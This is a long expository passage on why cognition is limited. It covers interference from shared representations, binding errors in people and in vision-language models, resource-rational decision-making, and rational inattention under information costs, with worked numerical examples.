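With billions of neurons working in parallel, the brain seems to have enough of them to make a second simple choice at the same time. People walk and talk at once, and the visual system combines hundreds of features simultaneously. Musslick and Cohen argue that the limit comes from how the brain uses its neurons. Tasks interfere when they rely on the same representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things such as "red". Cognitive control, the ability to direct behaviour towards a goal, then makes the tasks take turns.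 In the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, Cohen compares blaming control for the limit to blaming firemen for a fire because they are always there.

The problem appears in a tiny network that receives two stimuli, the colour of some ink and a printed word, each of which can be red or green. The network has two responses, saying a colour aloud and pressing a coloured button. One feature layer with two units, "red" and "green", connects the stimuli to the responses. Red ink and the word RED both switch on the red unit, and both responses depend on whichever unit is on.

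This network supports four tasks with eight links, four from the stimuli to the feature layer and four from that layer to the responses. The tasks are saying the ink colour, saying the word, pressing for the ink and pressing for the word. Separate pathways for the four tasks would need 16 links. Adding a pair of foot pedals would take two new links in the shared network and eight with separate pathways. Training the shared network to use the pedals for words would be enough for ink too, because both tasks would use the same two new links.

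Now suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink, and the network has to say the ink colour and press the button for the word at the same time. The units for red and green both switch on, and nothing marks which unit belongs to which task. If each response follows one of the units at random, both will be right only a quarter of the time. The network can get both right by doing the tasks in turn, with the word blocked while it names the ink and the ink blocked while it presses the button. Adding a thousand copies of each unit would not help, because all the copies of both units would be on.

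Tasks can interfere even if they seem to have nothing in common. Musslick and Cohen describe a network with separate features for colours and words that has learned to name colours aloud and to read words aloud. It then learns to point to words, using the same word features. Naming a colour and pointing to a word use different features and different responses. But doing both at once requires the word features and the voice to be active together, which also triggers reading the word aloud. Reading the word then competes with naming the colour. This kind of indirect interference could explain why a tone task and a letter task interfere with each other.

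Petri and colleagues analysed this mathematically in *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*. They represent each task as a point and join two points if the tasks interfere, directly or through a third task. The most tasks the network can do at once is the size of the largest set of points with no joins between them. In the ink-and-word network all four points are joined to one another, so it can do only one task at a time. Earlier simulations had found that even modest sharing sharply reduces this maximum and that making the network larger hardly raises it. These results are the best available answer to the question about billions of neurons.

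The theory also explains why practice helps people do two tasks at once, since separate pathways allow this but take longer to learn than shared ones. Musslick and Cohen cite evidence that the more practice separates the brain's activity patterns for two tasks, the better people become at doing them together. But the theory has more support from artificial networks than from brains. The behavioural evidence Musslick and Cohen cite that people prefer shared representations early in training was unpublished when they wrote.

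In this account, the scarce resource is time to learn. A creature with unlimited practice could build a separate pathway for every pair of tasks it might combine, but one that must handle new tasks quickly does better by reusing the pathways it has.

### Reusable parts and binding errors

A similar argument applies to items in working memory. *No Coincidence, George* (the title refers to Miller), by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, starts from the coloured squares. A brain could have a separate code for every combination of colour and position, but it would need 100 codes for ten colours and ten positions, and 1,000 if there were also ten shapes. With a code for each individual feature, it would need only 20 codes, or 30 with the shapes, and it could represent combinations that the person has never seen.

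If a red square is on the left and a green one on the right, the brain's codes for red, green, left and right are all active, as they would be if the squares swapped places. To tell the two scenes apart, the brain has to temporarily bind each colour to its position, and bindings that reuse the same codes interfere with one another. The interference is worse when similar things have similar codes. Coding orange much like red lets a person apply what they know about red to orange, but it also makes the two easier to confuse. Frankland and colleagues call this the "curse of generalization", and they used a neural network model to apply it to memory span, absolute judgement and rapid counting.

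Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, worked out the trade-off exactly for a simple case. Suppose a system treats two things as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other, and cannot measure similarity beyond that distance. Let b be the share of all possible things that fall within this distance of any given one. The system holds two items and then receives a probe.

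In an identification test, the probe is identical to one of the items. The other item also looks similar with probability b, and the system then has to guess, so it is right with probability 1 − b/2. In a generalisation test, the probe is something new and the system has to say which item is closer. It knows the answer if exactly one item is within range, which has probability 2b(1 − b), and otherwise it guesses. It is therefore right with probability ½ + b(1 − b). With n items, the probability of correct identification becomes

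(1 − (1 − b)^n) / (nb)

| Share of things that look similar (b) | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 4 items | Identification, 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% | 68% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 47% | 25% |

A system that generalises as well as it can, at b = 0.5, identifies one of eight items only a quarter of the time. The formula does not include the number of units, so adding more does not change this. The result assumes that the system cannot measure similarity beyond a certain distance. Nurisso and colleagues note that if it could measure even the faintest similarities precisely, both probabilities would approach 100% as similarity fell off more and more steeply with distance. Limited precision is itself a resource constraint, so the result still depends on a limited resource.

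### Binding errors in vision-language models

If binding errors come from reusable codes, artificial networks that learn such codes should make the same errors. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, using GPT-4o and three other leading models of the time that answered questions about images.

One test came from research on human vision. People immediately spot a green circle among red circles, however many red ones there are. They take longer to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts as the number of letters grows, because every other letter shares a feature with the target and they have to check the letters one by one. The models found the green circle every time, even among 50 others. On the letters, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and did much worse with more.

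The models also counted accurately up to about five objects, after which their accuracy fell quickly. People who see dots for a fifth of a second make no errors up to five or six. When describing crowded scenes, the models made more mistakes if shared features made the objects easy to mix up. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can report a yellow X. People make the same sort of error when they have to answer quickly. Showing the pairs of objects in separate images raised GPT-4v's accuracy at reporting all their features from 85% to 100%. The amount of input did not cause the errors, since a context window holds far more than six shapes.

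Similar behaviour does not prove a shared cause, so later experiments looked inside smaller models. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that one such model works out where an object is, then uses that position to look up its colour and shape. When they swapped the internal position signals of two objects, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

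Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, then tested whether it helps a model to attend to one object at a time, as people do. They first confirmed that a model's codes for coloured letters resembled reusable parts (a correlation of 0.93) more than separate codes for each combination (0.63). They then trained some copies to answer directly, and others to give each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. Both versions learned the training tasks. After training on images of 6 to 10 objects, however, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero as the number of objects rose towards 15, while the pointing version still counted well. Listing the objects in words was evidently not enough, because Campbell and colleagues had already asked their models to describe them one by one. The pointing method needed worked examples for each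 task, and both versions struggled with photographs.

These results support the idea that reusable codes and binding errors go together, but the link may not be necessary. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) analyses networks that convert an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and compare them. It proves that such lists can represent bindings compactly, with a length that grows with the square of the number of objects and only logarithmically with the variety of features. The networks fail largely because training rewards them very little for getting bindings right. Some limits would remain with better training, but binding errors in this kind of network seem to come more from how it learns than from a fundamental limit. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much binding information a network holds, which could help distinguish codes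 that lack the information from systems that fail to use it.

### One body, one direction

Other explanations do not depend on how the brain represents things. Zheng and Meister suggest that the earliest nervous systems mainly steered animals towards food and away from danger. An animal can go in only one direction at a time, so its brain had to settle on one path. If abstract thought evolved from these systems, this may explain why people follow one line of thought at a time.

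The psychologist Alan Allport made a related argument in 1987, which he called selection for action. A person picking fruit may see dozens of apples, but the hand can reach for only one, so only that apple's position must control the hand. This would be true even if the person had unlimited capacity to process apples, so attending to one thing does not by itself show that any resource is scarce. Hommel and Dreisbach describe a recent version of this functional view, which reinterprets many findings that psychologists had taken as evidence of limited resources.

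This argument explains selection within a single action well, but it explains the refractory period less well, because a mouth and a hand can move independently and nothing about the body prevents a person from naming a tone while pressing a key. Zheng and Meister's version can account for the delay, since a brain built to steer one body might make one decision at a time even when the limbs are free. But it would still need to be explained why practice can remove the delay, as the shared-representation account predicts.

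Neither version readily explains Oberauer's word lists, where people remembered the words but forgot where they belonged. Shared codes do explain this, but sharing alone does not explain why the limit should be about four items rather than two or ten. In Nurisso and colleagues' formula, the number depends on b, so testing a prediction would require measuring how widely people generalise over a set of colours and then how many of those colours the same people can hold in mind.

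## Choosing well when computation is limited

A person who follows one line of thought at a time, at about ten bits per second, can't compare every option before acting. They will often miss the best option but may still choose as well as anyone with the same brain could. Telling good thinking from bad therefore requires a standard of rationality that allows for these limits. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several, which differ in what they apply to and in how they account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

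### Four standards at a chessboard

Suppose a chess player has ten seconds to move. She has about 30 legal moves and needs two seconds to examine each, so she can look at five.

Perfect rationality requires the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is:

a* = argmax Σ p(o | a) u(o)

Here a is an action, o is an outcome, and "argmax" selects the action with the largest sum. The formula has no term for the time and effort that thinking takes. To meet this standard, the player would have to follow all 30 moves to the end of the game, which she couldn't do in a lifetime.

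Herbert Simon proposed a more modest standard in 1955. A satisficer sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. The player might decide that any move keeping a small advantage is good enough, find one after four seconds, and play it without considering the other moves.

Bounded optimality, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s, is a standard for judging programs rather than individual moves. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. A chess player's program might be to look at checks and captures first and play the best move she has seen when time runs out. This program misses a quiet winning move in some positions, but it is still bounded-optimal if no other method her brain could run would do better over all the games she will play.

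Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied this idea to people. In their version,

m* = argmax E[u(l) | m, E], over all m in M

where M is the set of minds that a given brain could support, E is the environment, and l is the whole history of what happens to a person with mind m. Nobody can work that out for an entire life, so they also define the best strategy for a single decision:

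h* = argmax { E[u(result) | h] − E[cost(h)] }, over all h in H

where H is the set of strategies the brain can carry out. The cost of a strategy depends on how long it takes, how much of the mind it ties up, and what those resources could have earned elsewhere. This is resource rationality. A resource-rational chess player might stop after six seconds because the likely improvement in her move is no longer worth the effort.

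The last two standards, bounded optimality and resource rationality, treat time differently. If the player has five minutes for the whole game, a second spent now is unavailable later. Bounded optimality accounts for this without a separate term, because a program that wastes seconds loses more games. Under resource rationality, the theorist has to specify how much the second is worth. The psychologist Richard Lewis and the computer scientist Andrew Howes, who had proposed much the same method in 2009, discussed this difference in a commentary printed with the article. They pointed out that a separate cost term lets a theory include mental effort, which has no effect on the chessboard, but also gives the theorist one more thing to adjust. Lieder and Griffiths replied that the formula for one decision follows from the formula for a lifetime, because the cost term represents what the decision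 takes away from later ones.

### What one more step of thinking is worth

The player can apply the same reasoning to each step of thought. The value of a step is

E[value of the best option after the step] − value of the best option now − cost of the step

Suppose a chess player has found a knight move that she thinks wins 55% of the time. She could spend two more seconds examining a rook sacrifice, which she puts at 50%. There is a 20% chance that a closer look raises her estimate for the sacrifice to 80%, and an 80% chance that it lowers it to 42.5%. She would switch only in the first case, gaining 25 percentage points, so examining the sacrifice is worth 5 points on average. She should do it if two seconds are worth less than that to her. If she had put the knight move at 85%, examining the sacrifice would have been worth nothing, because neither result could have changed her choice.

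This calculation also shows when satisficing is the best strategy. Imagine a long list of options whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose that the best so far has quality a. The next option beats it with probability 1 − a, and by (1 − a)/2 on average when it does. The searcher should therefore stop once (1 − a)²/2 falls to the cost of a look, c, which gives an aspiration level of

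a = 1 − √(2c)

Suppose a searcher examines options one at a time, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If examining each option subtracts 0.02 from the final value, the searcher should accept the first option above 0.8 and will examine five on average. If it subtracts 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the average search to ten options. Andrew Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information uses resources. The amount subtracted for each examination determines the aspiration level, which satisficing alone leaves unspecified.

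When further steps bring less and less progress, a person can also try a different approach instead of stopping. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, divides the progress a step makes by the effort it takes, and treats a lasting fall in this ratio as a sign that the current way of representing the problem has come to take too much effort. Looking for a new representation is worthwhile if the expected effort of finding it and then solving the problem with it is less than the expected effort of carrying on. On this account, tedium and frustration are useful because they track the falling ratio.

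John Napier complained in 1614 that long multiplications were tedious, and his remedy was logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose a table of logarithms cuts a multiplication from five minutes to one. A table that takes 1,000 hours to compute then saves that much time after 15,000 multiplications, which is a lot for one person but very few for all the astronomers and navigators of a continent. Aenugu supports the theory with episodes of this kind from the history of mathematics. They fit it well, but in all of them the search for something new succeeded, so they don't show whether people usually switch at the right moment.

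### One imagined case may be enough

People often decide by imagining how things might turn out. A driver choosing between two roads home may recall one recent trip or several. Each recalled or imagined case is a sample. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how many samples a person should draw when each takes time.

Suppose the main road is faster on 70% of days and the back road on the other 30%. The driver doesn't know this figure but can imagine days, each of which favours the main road with probability 0.7. He imagines k days and takes the road that was faster on more of them.

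With one sample he takes the main road 70% of the time, so his choice turns out right with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

With three samples, the majority favours the main road with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and he is right 61% of the time, up from 58% with one sample. Even unlimited samples would bring him only to 70%, because the back road is faster on 30% of days.

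Whether they are worth having depends on how long it takes to act on a choice. The table shows the number of correct choices per 1,000 sample-times, where a sample-time is the time it takes to imagine one case.

| Samples per choice | Chance of being right | Acting takes 2 sample-times | Acting takes 20 | Acting takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a blind guess) | 50% | 250 | 25.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 58% | 193 | 27.6 | 5.74 |
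| 3 | 61% | 123 | 26.7 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 63% | 91 | 25.4 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 65% | 72 | 24.1 | 6.07 |
| 9 | 66% | 60 | 22.8 | 6.06 |

When acting takes 20 sample-times, the driver does best with one sample per choice. In 2,100 sample-times the driver could make 100 choices on one sample each and get 58 right, or 91 choices on three samples each and get 56 right. When acting takes 100 sample-times, three samples are better than one, and seven are better than three. When acting takes only 2, one sample is better than three, but guessing without sampling is better than either.

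Guessing blindly is best there only because a mistake wastes only time. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, guessing gains nothing on average, and drawing one sample becomes the best policy for quick actions. In this example, it remains best until acting takes about 3.8 times as long as drawing a sample. Lieder and Griffiths report a similar threshold from Vul and colleagues' analysis, in which a single sample is best if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining the action.

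A person who decides from one sample chooses each option about as often as it is the right one. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it has long puzzled them because always choosing the likelier option would be right more often. Studies have found that people move from matching towards always choosing the likelier option as the money at stake rises. The theory can explain this if higher stakes make the decision more important relative to whatever else the person could do with the time. Doubling every reward in the person's life would not have this effect, since it would double all the rates in the table.

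Vul and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on few samples. In one experiment, people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. The share of people who put an object in a category almost perfectly matched the probability given by an ideal learner that weighs every possible rule. But the individual answers of more than 100 people showed that each person used one or a few rules, which differed from person to person. In another experiment, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the ideal prediction, and the spread of answers resembled the spread of real baking times.

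That spread could also arise because different people know different things about cakes. Better evidence comes from studies in which one person guesses the same quantity more than once. The errors of those guesses are partly unrelated, as they would be if each guess came from a new sample.

### Planning, click by click

Different ways of thinking can lead to the same choice, so we can infer little from a choice alone about how somebody reached it. *Rational use of cognitive resources* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by having people plan with mouse clicks that could be recorded. Participants steered a spider through a web of 17 circles along one of eight routes, each three moves long. Every circle after the start hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Clicking on a circle revealed its value after a three-second wait. In the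 basic version, people could click only on circles next to the start or next to one they had already opened. Under this rule there are more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks but only eight routes, so the clicks reveal far more about a strategy than the route does.

An unexplored route is worth zero points on average. Clicking on a first circle shows +5 or +10 half the time, and the participant can then go that way. Otherwise, the participant takes another route. The click is therefore worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.75 points, minus the value of three seconds.

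Looking only one click ahead, however, can make a planner stop too early. If the first click shows +10, no single further click can improve the choice, because even a −10 in the next circle would only bring the route level with the unexplored ones, and a rival first circle can at best tie. A planner who values clicks one at a time would therefore stop. But each branch of the web forks before its last move, and seeing both ends of the fork lets the participant take the better one, which is worth 4.4 points on average. Getting that gain takes three clicks, so a planner who values three seconds at one point should keep clicking.

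Callaway and colleagues therefore treated planning itself as a series of decisions and computed the best whole sequence of clicks. Apart from settings for random errors, their optimal model has one main adjustable number, the penalty for each click. They compared it with 48 models built from rules of thumb. Each searched in one of three orders (nearby circles first, one complete route at a time, or the most promising route first) and used some combination of four rules for cutting the search short, such as stopping at a good enough route or dropping a route after a large loss.

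Over four experiments, people's planning broadly matched the optimal model, and no single rule of thumb could account for it. People used familiar rules of thumb where these worked well, and changed strategy when the structure of the web changed. They also departed consistently from the optimal model by tending to look at circles in the order the spider would reach them. Callaway and colleagues suggest that some further mental limit, which they have not identified, may be responsible. The clicks are also an imperfect substitute for thoughts. The screen kept every revealed value visible, and the experimenters set the price of each step, so planning inside the head could follow a different pattern.

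Callaway, Lieder and colleagues introduced the task in an earlier version of the research, *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*. Lieder and Griffiths report that people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between winnings and time, although their individual steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Evidently people can take many different steps and lose little. The 86% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since evolution and learning can hardly distinguish between strategies that earn nearly the same.

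The approach has also predicted a strategy that nobody had described. In another mouse task, participants chose between bets whose payoffs were hidden until they clicked on them. For problems with low stakes and one outcome much more likely than the others, an algorithm found that the best strategy was to check each bet's payoff for that outcome and take the first bet that paid enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy specifically on those problems. This is better evidence for the approach than an explanation of a habit psychologists already knew about, because the theorists could not have chosen their assumptions to fit the result.

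### Stopping too early and too late

When people estimate a number, their answers tend to stay close to the number they started from. Psychologists call this anchoring and have usually taken it as a sign that people think too little. Lieder and Griffiths describe an analysis in which people adjust a first guess step by step and stop when further adjustment is no longer worth the time.

Suppose the right answer is 100, somebody starts from 50, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. The first adjustment reduces the error by 10 units, the next by 8, and the third by 6.4. If the time an adjustment takes is worth 2 units of accuracy, the person should make eight adjustments and answer about 92. If it is worth 5 units, they should make four and answer about 80. Somebody who started from 150 would stop at about 108 or 120, respectively. The two people disagree because they started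 from different points, although neither has made a mistake in allocating time.

On this account, anchoring should weaken when errors matter more and strengthen when time is short. Lieder and Griffiths say that many anchoring effects are consistent with this trade-off between accuracy and time. This result is weaker than the one for planning, where the experimenters could observe the steps.

In other tasks people think for too long. Psychologists often ask volunteers whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and pay them for correct answers over a fixed period. In a standard model, people add up the evidence for one side minus the evidence for the other and answer when the total reaches a threshold. For each difficulty one can calculate the threshold that earns the most per second, and people wait for more evidence than that. Similarly, in the copying experiments, people faced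 with a delayed view of the model they were copying memorised more and finished later than they needed to. A theory that treats both stopping too early and thinking too long as efficient has to explain why saving time would matter more when people estimate numbers than when they watch dots.

Researchers can study the effects of different limits by comparing children with adults. Until somewhere between the ages of 8 and 12, children often fail to combine what they see with what they have learned about a situation as adults do. They seem to have the right method but lack the capacity to use it in a complicated task. In a commentary on the article, the psychologists Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin report that six- and seven-year-olds combined what they saw with what they had learned as well as adults did once the experimenters made the task simpler.

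### Who finds the best strategy?

Exact reasoning with probabilities quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. Vul and colleagues point out that six variables can form more than 3 million patterns of cause and effect, and that ten objects can be sorted into groups in more than 100,000 ways. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that, in general, even an adequate approximation takes too much computation for such problems. Finding the best strategy for solving them seems harder still, since it means comparing many strategies over many problems. Anyone who wanted to shorten that comparison would need a strategy for doing so, then another strategy for choosing that one, and so on without end.

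Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never solve this problem in their heads. They only have to apply simple rules already supplied by evolution, learning and other people. When several rules are available, even a resource-rational mind may need a rule of thumb for choosing between them. The regress stops there because the definition of resource rationality ranks whole minds, including the part that chooses the strategy.

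The reply works for the definition, but evolution and learning are also searches, and they too may be too limited to solve the problem. In their commentary, the neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma and the economist Michael Woodford similarly argue that a learner would need to know an environment's statistics to recognise the best strategy for it, and that no finite experience can establish those statistics with certainty. Lieder and Griffiths accept this. They define a looser standard that uses only the information people have obtained, and they think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

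The same difficulty affects the sampling theory, whose calculations assume that a person can imagine a case with the right probability using a modest, fixed amount of effort. A driver can easily do this for the road home after taking it hundreds of times. For a question with 3 million possible answers, drawing one suitable sample may be the hard part.

### Costs chosen to fit

In the sampling example, one sample is best if acting takes between about 7 and 33 sample-times, three are best up to 55, five up to 80 and seven up to 112. An experimenter who finds that people use five samples can call them optimal by assuming that acting takes 60 sample-times, and could do the same for one or seven samples by assuming a different time. The theory predicts how many samples people will use only if someone has measured the action time independently.

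The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev makes this objection in his commentary. He notes that people give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states outright. They might be deciding perfectly from a distorted idea of the probabilities or poorly from an accurate one, and their choices would look the same. To show that people are rational, he argues, an experimenter would have to fix every limit in advance for each participant, and very few have done so. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus go further. They argue that a brain's architecture constrains it to do whatever it does, so the claim that it does its best is empty unless its limits are established independently.

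Lieder and Griffiths answer that limits are real and measurable, and that a model with an assumed limit should have to predict results it was not built to explain. They say they assume optimality to generate hypotheses, not to prove people rational. When behaviour departs from the prediction, the theorist learns that the model is missing a limit or a goal. Rahnev agrees that the assumption is useful for this. The planning experiments partly meet his demand, because one adjustable number had to account for thousands of clicks.

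Several commentators suggest narrowing the choice of limits. Christopher Bates and colleagues would measure every limit in bits. Cvetomir Dimov would take the limits from ACT-R, a computer model of the whole mind that researchers have already fitted to hundreds of tasks. Lieder and Griffiths welcome both ideas but doubt that one kind of limit covers everything, since storing something accurately and having time to work on it are different problems.

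Davis and Marcus list failures that are hard to see as economical: parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord, and people have died taking photographs of themselves. Tricks for memorising lists also show that ordinary memory falls short of what the brain can do, as S.F.'s recall of 82 digits did. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a strategy has to do well on average over the situations it is adapted to, so occasional disasters don't count against it, and that memory may be better suited to our ancestors' problems than to parachuting. The point about averages is sound, but the appeal to ancestors protects the theory by making it harder to test, because nobody can observe the ancestral environment and a theorist can adjust assumptions about it as easily as assumptions about computational costs.

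The other exchange concerns a weight illusion described by Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues. It involves three boxes of the same size, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. People who lift the heavy box alone and then all three together say that the heavy box feels heavier alone, which sensible reasoning should rule out because the three boxes include the heavy one. Lieder and Griffiths respond with a model in which people estimate volume and density separately, shift each estimate towards what is usual, and multiply the two.

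To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the usual object has the volume of 2.5 boxes and weighs 120 grams per box, and that people move each estimate halfway towards those values. They judge the single box to have a volume of 1.75 boxes and a density of 185 grams per box, which makes 324 grams. They judge the stack to have a volume of 2.75 and a density of 112, which makes 307 grams, so the single box seems heavier. But if the usual object has a volume of 2 boxes and weighs 180 grams per box, the estimates become 323 and 354 grams and the illusion disappears. A rational process could therefore produce the illusion, but showing that it does would require measuring what people expect of boxes.

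Mandelbaum and colleagues' other example is harder to answer. In a 1975 experiment, Christians read an invented news report that the New Testament's writers had known Jesus was not divine. Among those who believed the report, faith grew stronger. Lieder and Griffiths cite rational models of such reactions, but Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that these models rely on people distrusting the source, and these Christians had accepted the report. A shortage of time or memory doesn't explain why evidence would move a belief in the wrong direction. A wish to protect the belief would explain it, but that explanation depends on people's motives rather than on limits to their computation.

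### Simple rules that win anyway

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued for decades that simple rules can be more accurate than elaborate calculation. If so, people might use them even if thinking took no time or effort.

A more detailed method can predict worse because it has more to learn from the same data. Suppose a company wants to predict next week's sales for each of 100 shops and has figures for only one past week. The shops' true averages differ from one another by about 5 sales, and each shop's sales vary by about 10 from week to week. If the company assumes that each shop will repeat its last figure, its predictions miss the shops' true averages by about 10 sales. If it predicts the company-wide average for every shop, they miss by about 5. The simpler rule does better here because most of the difference between two shops in a single week is noise.

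Somebody who knew both spreads in advance could predict slightly better than either method by moving each prediction a fifth of the way from the company average towards the shop's own figure. That brings the typical error down to about 4.5. Simple rules therefore beat calculations that have to estimate too much from too little data. The best possible calculation still does better than a simple rule, but perhaps only slightly.

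In this example the scarce resource is data, and extra computation would not replace it. Lieder and Griffiths' looser standard can accommodate the case, since they judge strategies by the information a person has. But the example also means that a simple strategy is not, by itself, evidence that people are saving effort. Raising the stakes would help to show whether people use a simple rule to save effort or because it is more accurate. If they are saving effort, they should abandon the rule when a good answer is worth more, and otherwise they should keep it.

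## Choosing well when information is costly

A person can have all the data needed for a good decision and still use very little of it. Reading and comparing figures takes attention, and information from the world influences a person's deliberate actions at only about ten bits per second. Resource rationality weighs the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes. Other theories apply a similar trade-off to information. They count the bits that connect a person's situation with the action the person takes, and work out how best to use a limited number of them.

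### The least error for a given number of bits

Shannon's work on channel capacity concerned messages that have to arrive almost intact. Often an approximate message will do, and rate-distortion theory, which Shannon also founded, is the mathematics of the smallest error achievable with a fixed number of bits. It needs a measure d(x, y) of how bad it is to treat the true state x as if it were y. The problem is then to choose y for each x, possibly at random, so as to

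minimise E[d(x, y)] subject to I(X;Y) ≤ R

where R is the number of bits available.

Suppose someone has to report a long series of fair coin tosses using only half a bit per toss. The obvious method is to report every second toss and let the receiver guess the others, which gets 25% of them wrong. The best possible code gets only 11% wrong, because it spreads the errors over all the tosses in long blocks. For a fair coin, the smallest error rate D satisfies

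R = 1 − H(D)

where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. The faulty doorbell, which was wrong one time in ten and supplied 0.53 bits, lies exactly on this curve.

For a quantity that varies along a bell curve, each extra bit of information can halve the typical error. If a day's temperature typically differs from the average by 8 degrees, one bit can reduce the error to 4 degrees, two bits to 2 degrees and three bits to 1 degree. The first bit removes 4 degrees of error and the third removes only 1, so if each bit takes effort to get, at some point another bit is no longer worth the effort.

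### Sims and the slow shopkeeper

The economist Christopher Sims applied this idea to markets. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. Information may be free, like a price in a newspaper, but taking it in uses up capacity. People who use that capacity as well as possible are rationally inattentive, and they attend to things as if each bit of information had a price.

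One result is delay, which interested Sims because prices and spending respond to news more slowly than standard economic theory implies. Imagine a shopkeeper whose supplier's costs drift up and down at random, and who can take in half a bit of information about them a week. At best, she can close, on average, half the gap between her estimate and the true cost each week. If the cost suddenly rises by 8 euros, her estimate will have risen by about 4 euros after one week, 6 after two and 7 after three. With a whole bit per week, she could close three quarters of the gap each time. Her prices will lag behind her costs even though she is doing as well as her attention allows.

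An economist could get the same lag by assuming that the shopkeeper sees costs with some error. According to the summary of Sims (2005) in *Rational Inattention*, the advantage of his approach is that the form of the error follows from the person's decision problem rather than being assumed. A shopkeeper who sells umbrellas, for instance, should follow the weather closely and the price of sugar hardly at all. The approach also needs few assumptions about psychology.

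Sims's first models gave people a fixed capacity. Many later ones let people use as much as they like but subtract a fixed amount from their payoff for each bit. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets this amount as the value a manager's attention would have had in other tasks.

### A habit and a resource level

The clearest formula for choosing when information is costly comes from Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. The probability of choosing action a is

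p(a) = p0(a) · exp(βU(a)) / Z

Here U(a) is the utility of the action, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The habit, p0(a), is the probability that the agent would take the action without considering the case at hand. The resource level, β, sets how far the agent can move away from the habit. If β is zero, the agent follows the habit. As β increases, the agent takes the best action more reliably.

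The rule maximises

Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p0(a)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the information it takes to turn the habit into the final choice, which is zero if the agent keeps to the habit and grows as the choice departs from it. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't increase the total, so U(a) − (1/β) ln[p(a)/p0(a)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging this gives the rule. The logarithm is natural, so each bit of information subtracts 0.69/β units of utility from the total.

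Ortega and Braun derived the logarithm from three assumptions. The resources needed to reach an outcome depend only on its probability, less probable outcomes need more, and a change made in two steps needs the same total as one made all at once. The probabilities of successive steps multiply while the resources they need add, so the resources must depend on the logarithm of the probability.

An agent must choose between two actions with utilities of 1 and 0, and doesn't know which is which before thinking. If its habit is to choose each equally often and β = 1, the better and worse actions have relative weights of e (about 2.72) and 1, so after thinking it chooses the better one with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. If its habit is to choose the worse action 90% of the time, the weights become 0.27 and 0.9, and the probability of choosing the better action falls to 23%.

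| Resource level (β) | Even habit: chance of the better action | Bits used | Habit 90% for the worse action: chance of the better action | Bits used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 23% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 69% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.94 | 94% | 2.82 |

A bad habit takes a lot of information to overcome. At β = 3, the agent with the bad habit uses twice as many bits as the agent with the even habit and still makes six times as many mistakes.

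### Randomness, routine and categories

The best policy can involve some randomness. For the agent with the even habit and β = 1, guessing earns 0.5 on average and uses no information. Always choosing the better action earns 1 but uses a whole bit, which carries a penalty of 0.69 and leaves 0.31. Choosing the better action 73% of the time earns 0.73 with a penalty of 0.11, which leaves 0.62.

Mistakes are more common when the actions are closer in utility. At β = 3, an agent whose habit favours neither of two actions picks the worse one 5% of the time if their utilities differ by 1, and 43% of the time if they differ by 0.1. *Random Discrete Adjustment* shows that choice is necessarily random when information is costly, and that under fairly simple assumptions the probabilities follow the "logit" formula, which economists had long used to describe household choices. Matějka and McKay used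 rational inattention to derive probabilistic choice among a finite set of actions, and Engh (2026) extended the main results to arbitrary sets.

If an agent meets many situations, the best habit is the average of its behaviour across them, because this minimises the average number of bits it needs to depart from the habit. This minimum is the mutual information between situation and action, as in the rate-distortion problem.

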